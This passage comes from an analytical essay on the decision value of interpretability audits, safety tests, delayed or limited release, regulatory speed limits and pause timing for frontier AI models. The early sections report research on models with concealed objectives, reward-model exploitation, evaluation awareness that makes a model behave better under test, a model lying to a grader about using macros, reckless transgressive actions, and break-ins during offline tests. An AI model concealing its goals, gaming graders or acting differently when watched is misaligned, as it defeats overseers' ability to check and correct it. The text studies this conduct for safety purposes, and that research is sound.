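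The result provides little evidence about how much interpretability would add to a decision about whether to release a frontier model. The judge knew what to look for and had only two models to tell apart, neither of which was trained to hide anything. The judge was also a language model working from one piece of text at a time, whereas a safety team can question a model for weeks and discuss the findings.

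The payoff was accuracy, which treats a missed danger and a false alarm as equally bad. About half the cases came from each model, so a four-point gain in accuracy could mean flagging eight percentage points more of the toxic cases or eight points fewer of the clean ones. In the running example, with the 5% prior, the first improvement to the test would be worth 4 and the second 7.6.

### Audits of hidden objectives

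Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set auditors a harder problem in 2025. They trained a model with the hidden objective of doing whatever it believed would score well with the *reward model*, the software that grades answers during training. The training data included documents describing 52 fictional errors in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to exploit most of these errors and to conceal that it did. Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the teams found it.

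The study showed that auditors can find a hidden objective, but it did not isolate what interpretability added. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that success in earlier versions of this audit depended crucially on access to the training data. The audit changed the auditors' explanation of the model's odd behaviour, but it could not change a release decision because the model existed only for the exercise.

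In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with AI agents as the auditors and a new tool, the natural language autoencoder. One copy of the model turns activations into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activations from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. Agents that could not see the training data found the hidden motivation 12–15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% without it, even with other interpretability tools.

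That is an incremental value in the sense used here, measured in audits won rather than in money or lives. This value also depended on what else the auditor could use. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, including the fictional ones, searching worked well by itself and the tool added no benefit.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared interpretability tools with behavioural tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it was trained not to admit. An AI agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. It succeeded in 58.0% of runs with the best behavioural tool, which used a second AI to write varied passages for the model to continue. Interpretability tools did worse overall than this behavioural tool. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from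 written descriptions and had weaker training in concealment. On models with stronger training in concealment, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

One planted behaviour was scepticism about laws to regulate AI. On one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs by chatting alone, in eight with a sparse autoencoder and in 15 with the best behavioural tools. Interpretability looks very useful here compared with chat alone, but much less useful compared with better prompting. An estimate of how much interpretability adds should compare it with the best behavioural testing that the same money would buy.

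Some tools made the agent less successful. One altered a model's activations to make it more honest, but this often produced false confessions of faults. The agent followed these leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy for interpretability tools to find. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied odd behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, the model Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They collected many such cases and asked a second AI to predict, from the original conversation, whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Three interpretability tools, including a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder, did not improve its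 predictions.

Karvonen and colleagues' explanation is that a planted behaviour often shows up in the activations as a concept unrelated to the conversation, which an auditor can look for. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the conversation, so it doesn't stand out. The tools tended to show both the cause and the behaviour without connecting them. Among edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

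This is evidence against these tools for one kind of question, which anyone with access to the model can answer by making the edit and running it. The experiment therefore does not cover the cases where interpretability would be most useful. It also excluded methods that alter the model's activations.

### Internal evidence before deployment

Several of Anthropic's published assessments have used evidence from inside the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, often recognised safety tests. It would then "generally behave unusually well", according to the company's assessment, quoted in Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. Researchers looked for internal features connected with this recognition and suppressed them.

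Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a test in which the model ran an industrial plant. Normally the model recognised the test and refused to take part. With a feature for "fake or suspicious content" suppressed, it kept production at its maximum while contaminated water poisoned people downstream. Across all the suppression attempts, however, the model behaved at least about as well as earlier Claude models. In ordinary runs, the features only weakly predicted which responses would be misaligned.

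This evidence suggested that the model had scored well partly because it recognised the tests. It also supported the decision to release the model. The study could still have been worth running even though it didn't change that decision, because a much worse result under suppression would have been a reason to delay. Anthropic recommended making such internal audits a standard part of safety evaluation before release.

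The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 produced two more cases. In one, an early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions from the natural language autoencoder suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. This led researchers to the faulty training data that caused the behaviour, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

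Researchers might have guessed the same cause from behaviour alone. Karvonen and colleagues described the language switching to two older Claude models and asked for possible causes. The models' first three guesses included the correct cause in 16 of 20 attempts. The internal evidence may still have helped researchers decide which guess to check first.

In the other case, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had relied on an answer it worked out in advance, and a separate method of tracing the computation supported this. This explanation was less worrying than deception, which had also been possible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not report any effect on the release.

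In April 2026, the same tool found signs that Claude Mythos Preview was thinking about how to mislead a grader. The model had been told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but it used one and wrote in its answer that it had not. Anthropic released the model only to selected partners, but its *System Card* (2026) attributes this restriction largely to the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, which evaluators had seen in its behaviour. Anthropic had also delayed wide internal use of the model for a 24-hour alignment review. Internal evidence could have changed a decision at that point, but the model passed the review.

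In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions for a user's benefit, and that internal evidence indicated the model recognised them as transgressive at the time. Here too the evidence changes the explanation of the behaviour, but this change has practical consequences, because teaching the model to recognise wrongdoing is unlikely to be enough if it already recognises that an action is wrong.

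Later in the year, Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. In these published accounts, evidence from model internals changed explanations and guided repairs, but the stated reasons for the restricted release and the higher risk rating were based on behaviour. Companies may not publish everything that influenced a decision, so interpretability could have influenced these decisions more than the documents show.

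### Independent evidence with unknown error rates

The strongest reason to fund interpretability is that a model may fake its behaviour. *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* raised this concern soon after OpenAI published its safety tests of GPT-4. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* adds that monitoring a model's behaviour cannot reveal knowledge that the model has but does not express.

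Even honest behaviour can leave a model's aims unclear, because many different objectives can explain the same answers. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a method that infers a model's objective from its answers and narrows the range of possible objectives as more answers come in. Staged answers could still mislead the method.

Internal evidence can differ from what a model writes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder to look for signs of evaluation awareness in Claude. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, they found these signs in 16% of cases, although Claude never mentioned being evaluated. The rate was 26% on a set of programming problems and below 1% in real conversations with users. The signs generally became less common when the researchers rewrote test questions to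 look more realistic.

A tool that usually misses hidden motives can still be useful for this purpose if it raises few false alarms. Suppose it finds a hidden motive in 15% of dangerous models, as in the best of the agent audits, and wrongly reports one in 1% of safe models (the 1% is invented). A positive finding would multiply the odds of danger by 15. At the 5% prior, that is enough to reverse a clean result from the running example's test. Finding nothing would multiply the odds by 0.86, which is little reassurance.

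Nobody knows the real false-alarm rate of these tools. Karvonen and colleagues point out that developers use them mostly on questions with no known answer, such as whether an unspoken suspicion affected what a model did.

The descriptions can also be wrong. Natural language autoencoders often invent details of the text the model was reading. Researchers can catch those errors by checking the text, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way. They therefore give more weight to themes that recur and look for confirmation from other methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that their measure of awareness is suitable for comparing tests, but that a score of 20% does not mean the model suspects a test 20% of the time. In a test that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the tool detected awareness less often than the model stated it outright, partly because the researchers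 sampled only 50 points in each long response.

Evidence from a model's internals is also only partly independent of evidence from its behaviour. A natural language autoencoder starts as a copy of the model it describes, so it may share that model's blind spots. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that its descriptions may be honest even when the model's own reports would not be, because its training rewards complete descriptions.

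An interpretability tool, like a behavioural test, can do harm if its users trust the wrong error rates. Take the invented tool from the start of this section, at the 5% prior, with a behavioural test that catches only 40% of dangerous models. If the tool's false-alarm rate is 10%, as the company believes, the company should follow the tool whenever the two disagree, and the tool adds 10. If the true rate is 30%, following the tool saves 30 but loses 28.5 in false alarms. The net gain is 1.5, which is 9 less than the test alone would have given. A company that knew the true rate would ignore the tool, because the tool can add value only if its false-alarm rate is below about 21%.

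Developers can start measuring a tool's false alarms by running it on ordinary use, where the correct answer is usually clear. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to check 50 coding conversations from inside Anthropic for signs that the model thought it was being tested. The tool flagged two, and in both the user was discussing how to design evaluations.

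## Valuing delay and limited release as options

A company often has to hold back a finished model while researchers run safety tests and do interpretability research on it. The calculations so far have mostly assumed that the company loses nothing by waiting. When it does lose something, it has to decide whether what it will learn is worth more than what it loses by waiting. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, first for decisions about land and wildlife and later for business investments.

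### The irreversibility argument

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends that a government flood a wild valley for a dam if the expected benefits exceed the expected costs. In 1974 two papers, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry, showed that this rule favours building too often. Once the government builds the dam, it cannot get the valley back if it learns that the valley was worth more than anyone thought. If it waits, it can use what it learns and still build if the valley turns out to be worth little. The ordinary analysis leaves out this benefit of waiting. Arrow and Fisher concluded in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that an efficient policy will generally restrict the irreversible activity to some extent.

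Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularized a similar argument about business investment in a 1994 book. In one of their examples, a firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 now. Next year the price will move to either $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has an expected profit of $600, so under the ordinary rule the firm should build. But if the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected profit is $773 in today's money, even though it misses the first year's sales.

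The argument requires that the firm can postpone the investment, cannot recover the money once it is spent, and will learn something useful while it waits. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, because the firm in this example cares only about average profit.

### Two measures of option value

Economists use two different measures of what waiting is worth, and people often confuse them. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, sets out both in a model with two periods. *Quasi-option value*, which comes from the work on land and wildlife, is the gain from learning, given that the decision-maker waits:

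quasi-option value = value of waiting and learning − value of waiting without learning

*Real option value*, which comes from Dixit and Pindyck, is the net gain from being able to wait:

real option value = value of the best choice if waiting is possible − value of the best choice if it is now or never

In the running example, suppose waiting for the test multiplies all later payoffs by 0.9 (another invented figure). At the 5% prior, deploying now is worth 45. Waiting and then deciding without new information is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Waiting for the test result is worth 0.9 × 75.5 = 67.95. The quasi-option value is therefore 67.95 − 40.5 = 27.45, and the real option value is 67.95 − 45 = 22.95.

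The table compares this case with a higher prior and with a much more costly delay.

| | 5% prior, delay factor 0.9 | 10% prior, delay factor 0.9 | 5% prior, delay factor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 45 | −10 | 45 |
| Wait without learning | 40.5 | 0 | 22.5 |
| Wait for the test | 67.95 | 54.9 | 37.75 |
| Quasi-option value | 27.45 | 54.9 | 15.25 |
| Real option value | 22.95 | 54.9 | 0 |
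| Best choice | Wait | Wait | Deploy now |

In the last column, the company would learn something worth 15.25 if it waited, but it should still deploy now because it would lose more than that by delaying. So a positive real option value is enough to justify a delay, but a positive quasi-option value is not. Anyone arguing for delaying a model because of its "option value" should say which of the two they mean.

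Fisher argued in 2000 that real option value and quasi-option value were equivalent. Mensink and Requate showed otherwise in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, which separates real option value into quasi-option value and the value of postponement alone. In the first column, postponement alone is worth 40.5 − 45 = −4.5, so the quasi-option value is 27.45 but the real option value is 22.95. At the 10% prior the two measures are equal, because the company would not deploy without more information and so loses nothing by waiting.

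Quasi-option value is still useful for explaining why a delay is worthwhile. If most of the gain comes from learning, the company should make sure the planned research happens during the delay. Traeger recommends real option value as the simpler guide to the decision, and quasi-option value for showing what the decision-maker gains by learning and gives up by waiting.

At the 5% prior, waiting for the test is the company's best choice if the delay factor is above 45 / 75.5, or about 0.6, meaning that delay reduces the later value by less than about 40%. This calculation treats a later disaster as less bad than an immediate one, which many people would reject. If delay reduces only the benefits, waiting for the test is worth 0.9 × 85.5 − 10 = 66.95, and the company should wait unless delay reduces them by more than about 36%.

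### Releasing a little

A company can also learn about a model by releasing it to a small group of users. Suppose this pilot carries a tenth of the benefits and harms of full deployment and yields the same information as the test. At the 5% prior, the pilot itself is worth 0.1 × 45 = 4.5. The later decision is still worth 67.95, so the total is 72.45, which is better than waiting with no release.

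At the 10% prior, the same pilot would lose 1 on average, for a total of 53.9, compared with 54.9 from waiting. If the company can get the same evidence without a pilot, running one makes sense only when the model is worth deploying on present evidence. A company that would otherwise withhold the model has reason to run a pilot only if it would learn something it couldn't learn in the laboratory.

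A small pilot may reveal less than a full test. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of full adoption. On that assumption, a pilot a tenth the size of full deployment would expose a dangerous model only 10% of the time. If the company relied on the pilot alone, the total at the 5% prior would be 49.5, below the 67.95 from waiting for the test.

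A pilot may also be more dangerous than its size suggests. If the harm is bad advice to customers, a pilot with a tenth of the customers will probably cause about a tenth of it. But one user could build a weapon, and one copy of a model could attack other organisations' computers. If a dangerous model would do its full damage even in the pilot, the company would lose 50 on average from the pilot instead of 5. Even if the same disaster could not happen again after full deployment, the total would be only 36.45. This is worse than deploying fully at once, because the company takes the whole risk of disaster for a tenth of the immediate benefit.

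Between these extremes, the choice depends on how likely a dangerous model is to cause the full loss during the pilot, assuming it otherwise does no damage. If the company would get the test result even without the pilot, the pilot is better than waiting only if this probability is below about 23%. If the company could learn only from a pilot, the pilot would be better than immediate deployment only if the probability were below about 79%.

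Business studies of pilots usually assume that this problem doesn't arise. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy an AI system now, run a pilot, or wait for better models. The pilot is better than waiting exactly when the skills the firm gains from it are worth more than the pilot costs. Faster progress in AI can make the firm delay full deployment, because a system installed now may benefit little from later improvements. If progress becomes more uncertain but its average stays the same, waiting and piloting become more attractive, while the value of deploying now doesn't change.

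In Tewari's model, a firm that abandons a pilot loses only the amount it spent on it. That is reasonable for an office assistant, but a company piloting a potentially dangerous AI model doesn't know how much it could lose. Restricting access may not limit the loss either, as the Claude models' break-ins during supposedly offline tests showed.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

A company choosing between a delay and a pilot needs to know how it will learn about the technology's dangers. Some dangers become clearer over time even if nobody uses the technology, while others appear only in use. Economists have modeled AI adoption under each assumption and reached very different conclusions.

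In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that society learns about a new technology's risks by waiting. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may lead to a disaster. If it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be larger the more productive the technology has become. The longer society goes without a disaster, the more confident it becomes that none is coming, and it learns at the same rate however many sectors have switched. They made this assumption about the rate of learning for simplicity, but they also think that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread.

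The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. The numerical example assumes a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, with an average wait of 20 years if it is. Half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back, and the damage in each sector would be one to five times its output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, but almost 60 years if the new technology grows by 3.8%.

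Faster growth from a new technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, because it makes a disaster more damaging and puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of the total. When the possible damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

The figures of 40 and 60 years depend heavily on how slowly society learns. If a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, 20 years without one would lower its probability only from 20% to about 8%, and 40 years would lower it to about 3%. A laboratory that could settle the question in a year would remove most of the reason to wait so long.

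Gans assumes learning by use, meaning that adopting the technology reveals its harms. Suppose that the running example's payoffs apply to full use in each of two periods, and that delay multiplies second-period payoffs by 0.9. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt the technology only if the probability that it is harmful were below the usual threshold of about 9%. If adoption is reversible and full use reveals the truth after one period, the planner should adopt it at any probability up to about 16%. At 15%, for example, adoption loses 65 on average in the first period, but the option to continue only if the technology is safe gains 76.5 on average in the second.

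If adoption is irreversible, the planner has to balance the need to learn against the danger of getting stuck. At an 8% probability of danger, a planner who could learn nothing would adopt the technology fully, but one who learns by use should begin with about 58% of full adoption. At 10%, the planner who could learn nothing would not adopt it at all, whereas the one who learns by use should begin with about 44%. (Two formulas in Gans's draft contain algebraic slips, so these figures come from the payoffs that the draft states.)

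Gans compares learning by use with "lab learning", which happens without adoption, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume in their model. The table shows how the prospect of learning changes the amount of adoption in the first period.

| Source of learning | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Use | More | Less if the planner would otherwise adopt; sometimes more if not |
| Laboratory | No change | Less if the planner would otherwise adopt; no change if not |

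Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, reaches a similar conclusion about releasing genetically modified organisms. If new information can come only from an irreversible commitment, the usual reason to hold back may disappear.

A third model, by Sérgio Rebelo with João Guerreiro and Pedro Teles (2023), studies "beta testing", in which developers try out an AI system before general release. This model is harder to classify. Gans places it close to lab learning because a beta test can produce information with almost no adoption, while Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, list it under learning by doing. The two descriptions are compatible if a very small release is both informative and nearly harmless, like the pilot worth 72.45 in the running example.

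Which assumption is better depends on the harm. Evaluators can test in a laboratory whether a model gives useful instructions for making a weapon, but an AI tutor's effect on students' motivation over several years is harder to test there because it depends on how teachers and students adapt. Gans gives education and social media as cases where laboratory tests may reveal a system's direct effects but miss the wider ones.

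Harms that people can discover only through use often build up slowly, and a company or government often has some chance of correcting them. For sudden and irreversible harms, learning through use may mean learning from the disaster itself. A developer that defends an early release as a way to learn should therefore name the harm it expects to learn about and explain how it would notice that harm in time.

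### Adaptive speed limits

A regulator usually knows less about a model than the company that built it, and the company may suffer only part of the harm if things go wrong. Koh and Sanguanmoo ask what rule a regulator should set in this situation. In their model, information can arrive both as time passes and as the company develops or deploys the technology on a larger scale. The company chooses the scale in each period and can never reduce it.

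Their answer is an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on scale that the regulator adjusts as it learns. The regulator sets the cap by working out how quickly it would expand the technology if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. The company may stay below the cap without penalty but may not exceed it. In the running example, such a rule might allow a pilot now and full deployment only after a clean test.

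Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that under this rule, society does at least as well on average as it would if the regulator controlled the technology directly, whatever the company privately learns and however it weighs gains and losses within the limits of the model. They also prove that no other rule, including a tax, gives society a better guarantee.

The earlier case, in which the company loses 1,000 in a disaster and society loses 10,000, shows why the proof works. The company would want to deploy if the probability of disaster were below the usual 9%, while society would want it to deploy only below about 1%. Any private evidence that makes the company hold back would therefore also make society want it to hold back. The regulator can let the company go as slowly as it likes without seeing the evidence, and needs only to stop it from going too fast.

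The guarantee rests on strong assumptions:

- The technology is either good or bad. Expanding a good one always helps society, and expanding a bad one always harms it.
- The company knows at least as much as the regulator.
- The company's payoff is an increasing convex function of society's, which means roughly that the company gives at least as much weight to gains, relative to losses, as society does.
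- The regulator can measure the scale of the technology and enforce the cap completely.

The third assumption fails if a company would pay for most of the damage but its customers would get most of the benefits. That company might be too cautious, and a cap can't make it go faster. The second assumption fails if government testers discover a danger before the company does, although the testers could solve this by telling the company. The model also has only one company, so it leaves out the pressure a rival might put on the company or the regulator.

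The guarantee is a minimum and gives little indication of how well the rule does on average. A company that has privately established that its model is safe must still wait for the regulator to learn this. Research that gives regulators better information can reduce the loss from waiting, because they can raise the cap sooner for safe models. A safety evaluation can therefore be valuable even if the company learns nothing new from it.

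Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider whether the regulator would keep to its rule. A regulator that announces a heavy tax may later prefer to drop it, and a company that expects this may change its behaviour to influence the next rule. When the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that both offers the guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it. The results still hold if delay also gives researchers time to make the technology safer.

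The model does not show how high the cap should be for any actual AI system. Setting it would require estimating the benefits, the harms and the speed of learning, which are the same uncertain inputs the company needs for its own decision. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them.

### When learning does not favour caution

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, shows that people who expect to learn more later should do less now only for some decisions, though the irreversibility argument can suggest that they always should. Epstein compares decision-makers who have the same beliefs today but expect different amounts of information before their next decision, using Blackwell's definition of a more informative experiment.

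When a choice is all-or-nothing and irreversible, the prospect of better information can be a reason to wait but never a reason to commit, because only someone who has waited can use the information. The same is true in Epstein's example of a planner who can pave over any amount of farmland for highways. The more the planner expects to learn about the future value of farms and roads, the less land they should pave now.

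For other partial commitments, expecting to learn more can justify committing either less or more now. Epstein considers a person who divides their wealth between spending and saving and will later learn more about the return on savings. Because spending is irreversible, the person has a reason to spend less now and keep more money to invest once the information arrives. But better information will also make the remaining money go further, so the person can afford to spend more now. Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly extra spending loses its value to the person, and in one standard case the two cancel exactly.

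In another example, a firm has to order machines before it learns more about the price of its product, but can hire workers afterwards. If workers can't easily replace machines, better information may lead the firm to order more machines, because it will be able to match its workforce to them more accurately. A developer deciding how widely to release a model may face a similar choice. If it expects useful reports from users in time to adjust the safeguards, it may have reason to release the model more widely, even if it can't withdraw the model completely.

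A different objection is that many staged decisions are not options, a point Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal made about business strategy in 2004. In Tewari's summary of their conditions, a staged decision is an option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to act later, a limited possible loss and a real decision to make when the time comes.

A staged release can fail each condition. A company has no credible right to stop if it has already promised the full model to customers. The possible loss is not limited if the first stage could cause a catastrophe or if the company publishes the weights. The company has no real later decision to make if it will move to the next stage on a fixed date regardless of what it finds. In the running example, a company that delays for the test but would deploy even after a flag gets 40.5 instead of 45, because it loses value by waiting and doesn't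 act on the result.

### The same argument about regulation

People also use option value to argue that governments should wait before regulating AI. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, argues that regulators hold a real option because they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more about which problems need new rules. A law passed too early may address the wrong problem. While they wait, Rinehart argues, governments can rely on existing tools such as consumer protection, product recalls and the courts. Rinehart acknowledges that the government's freedom to act later creates uncertainty for companies.

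The same mathematics applies to delaying a model and to delaying a law, but each side treats a different step as irreversible. Supporters of delaying a model point out that a government can lift a restriction but cannot undo a catastrophe, while supporters of delaying regulation point out that bad rules can last for decades and that a society never recovers the benefits it missed.

In the running example, suppose a government can either let the company deploy now, which is worth 45, or ban deployment until the test is finished, which is worth 67.95 if the government then follows the result. Suppose also that the ban might become permanent whatever the test showed, in which case the model would be worth nothing. The ban is the better choice only if the probability that it becomes permanent is below about 34%.

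The government could instead allow deployment now, run the test while people are using the model, and order the company to withdraw the model if the test flags it. If a safe model withdrawn by mistake would be worth nothing, this is better than the temporary ban only if withdrawal would prevent more than about 81% of the damage. Withdrawal may prevent that much for a chatbot that gives unreliable advice, but almost certainly not for a model whose weights are public.

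Rinehart writes that for existential risks, "detection is more important than prevention". That can be right if detection comes early enough to prevent the loss, but if the first clear sign of danger is the catastrophe itself, the regulator will have no chance to use its option.

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, take a position between the two. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but immediately acquire the means to regulate well later, such as reporting requirements for developers, protection for whistleblowers and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They agree with Rinehart that early rules often fail. One of their examples is a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. But they argue that a government that starts to prepare only when the risks are unmistakable will probably be too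 late. In Adner and Levinthal's terms, Winter and Bullock's proposals would give the government a credible right to act and a real decision to make.

These measures would be cheap for companies and useful whether or not strict regulation turned out to be necessary. But option value doesn't justify Winter and Bullock's stronger claim that governments should be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount on them. However high the stakes, information is never worth more than perfect information would be, and each additional measure has to improve on the ones already in place.

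This approach also keeps the government's options open, but not necessarily society's, because companies may release models that nobody can recall while officials gather information and expertise. Whether that is acceptable depends on how dangerous the models are, so the approach works only if the government can tell when to stop preparing and act.

Experience since the first calls for a pause does not settle the argument over delay. In 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Koh and Sanguanmoo think that with hindsight the letter seems premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from building them. What people learned is evidence for learning by use. The lack of harm is a weaker reason, because a good outcome doesn't show that the risk was worth taking.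 In the running example, a company that deploys without testing avoids disaster 95% of the time, but waiting for the test is still the better decision.

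## Choosing how long to pause and when to do the research

So far, we have considered only one benefit of waiting, which is that the company can learn whether a model is dangerous. Researchers can also use the time to make the model less likely to be dangerous. Many models of AI pauses include only this second benefit.

### Time that reveals risk and time that reduces it

Suppose the company in the running example can use a pause to run its test, do safety work that halves the probability that the model is dangerous, or do both. The table shows how much each choice adds to expected value before subtracting the value lost by waiting. All the figures are invented.

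| Prior probability of danger | Test only | Safety work only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30.5 | 27.5 | 37.8 |
| 10% | 61 | 45 | 75.5 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 32 |

At the 5% prior the two gains overlap, because the test is less likely to find danger in a safer model. Adding them gives 58, but the combined gain is 37.8. At a 40% prior, each project has value only if the other is also done. The company would withhold the original model even after a clean test, and it would withhold the safer model, with its 20% probability of danger, if it were untested. It would deploy only after a clean test on the safer model, so an analyst who valued the two projects separately would reject both.

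The two uses of time also call for different plans. If risk falls at a known rate and nobody learns anything else, the company can fix the release date in advance. If tests may bring good or bad news, it needs a policy for what to do after each result.

### State hazard and step hazard

Waiting can be dangerous too. A *hazard* is the probability per unit of time that a catastrophe occurs, given that it hasn't already. *State hazard* is the danger of each month spent in some situation, such as using a model of a certain capability. *Step hazard* is the danger of each advance in capability, such as training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in a 2014 book, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies it to AI laboratories.

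Slowing down adds state hazard, because the laboratory spends more months at each level, but it doesn't change the total step hazard, because the laboratory still makes the same advances. During a complete pause, only the state hazard continues. Suppose that using the current model carries a 0.5% risk each month and the next advance carries a 10% risk. A six-month pause adds about 3% risk, so it makes people safer only if research during those months cuts the 10% risk by at least about three percentage points.

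### When waiting stops being worthwhile

In 2021, Damon Binder proposed a rule for when to launch a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises it. In his model, humanity faces a constant hazard, d, from other causes such as war or engineered disease until the launch. A successful launch ends that hazard, and a failed one is fatal. The probability of a good outcome from launching at time t is Q(t) × A(t), where Q(t) is the probability that humanity survives until t and A(t) is the probability that a launch at t succeeds.

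Waiting a little longer lowers Q at the proportional rate d and raises A at the proportional rate A′(t) / A(t). Humanity should therefore wait as long as

A′(t) / A(t) > d

and launch when the two are equal. If r is the risk that a launch fails, and safety research lowers it at a constant proportional rate g, then A = 1 − r and A′ = g × r. Substituting these into the rule gives the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

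r* = d / (g + d)

For example, suppose the background hazard is 0.1% a year and research lowers the launch risk by 10% a year, so that g is about 0.105. Waiting is then worthwhile until the risk falls to about 0.9%. If the risk starts at 20%, that would take 29 years.

### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, who will eventually die even without AI. In his model, they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. After a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected lifespan of about 40 years.

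People can also wait for safety research to lower the risk, but some of them will die in the meantime. If m₀ = 1/40 is the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 the rate afterwards, Bostrom's assumptions imply that waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk falls to

r* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + g)

This is almost Binder's formula, with the ordinary death rate of 2.5% a year in place of the hazard of extinction. The threshold is now about 19% if research lowers the risk by 10% a year. If the risk starts at 20%, people should wait eight months instead of 29 years.

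*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for many combinations of starting risk and progress, including these:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
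| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

Very slow and very fast progress in safety research both favour an early launch, while progress at intermediate speeds favours the longest delays. When progress is very slow, waiting loses lives and reduces the risk only slightly. When it is very fast, the risk soon becomes so low that further waiting would achieve little.

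The recommendations for slow progress are sensitive to how much people value future years of life. If they value each year 3% less than the one before, the best delay for a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year rises from zero to 29 years. With progress of 50% a year, the best delay stays at 3.9 years.

Bostrom also argues for pausing late. Before a superintelligent system exists, researchers have to study weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can examine the system itself, run it in confinement and use it to help with the research. In one scenario, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system becomes available, then at 25% for a year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. The first 1.3 years would roughly halve the risk, but halving it again at 5% a year would take more than 13 years. For a starting risk of 20%, the best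 pause is therefore 1.3 years. Bostrom advises moving quickly until the system exists and then being prepared to slow down before deploying it fully. This advice depends on the assumed rates of progress.

Most of Bostrom's models use a single rate for everything safety work achieves, but one separates risk reduction from information. In that model, a new system has one of seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, which the decision-maker considers equally likely. Researchers run a test each time safety work has lowered the risk by another 20%. Bostrom compares the best policy using these tests with the best fixed pause without them. Safety progress follows the same schedule in both cases, so the difference between their results is the value of the information.

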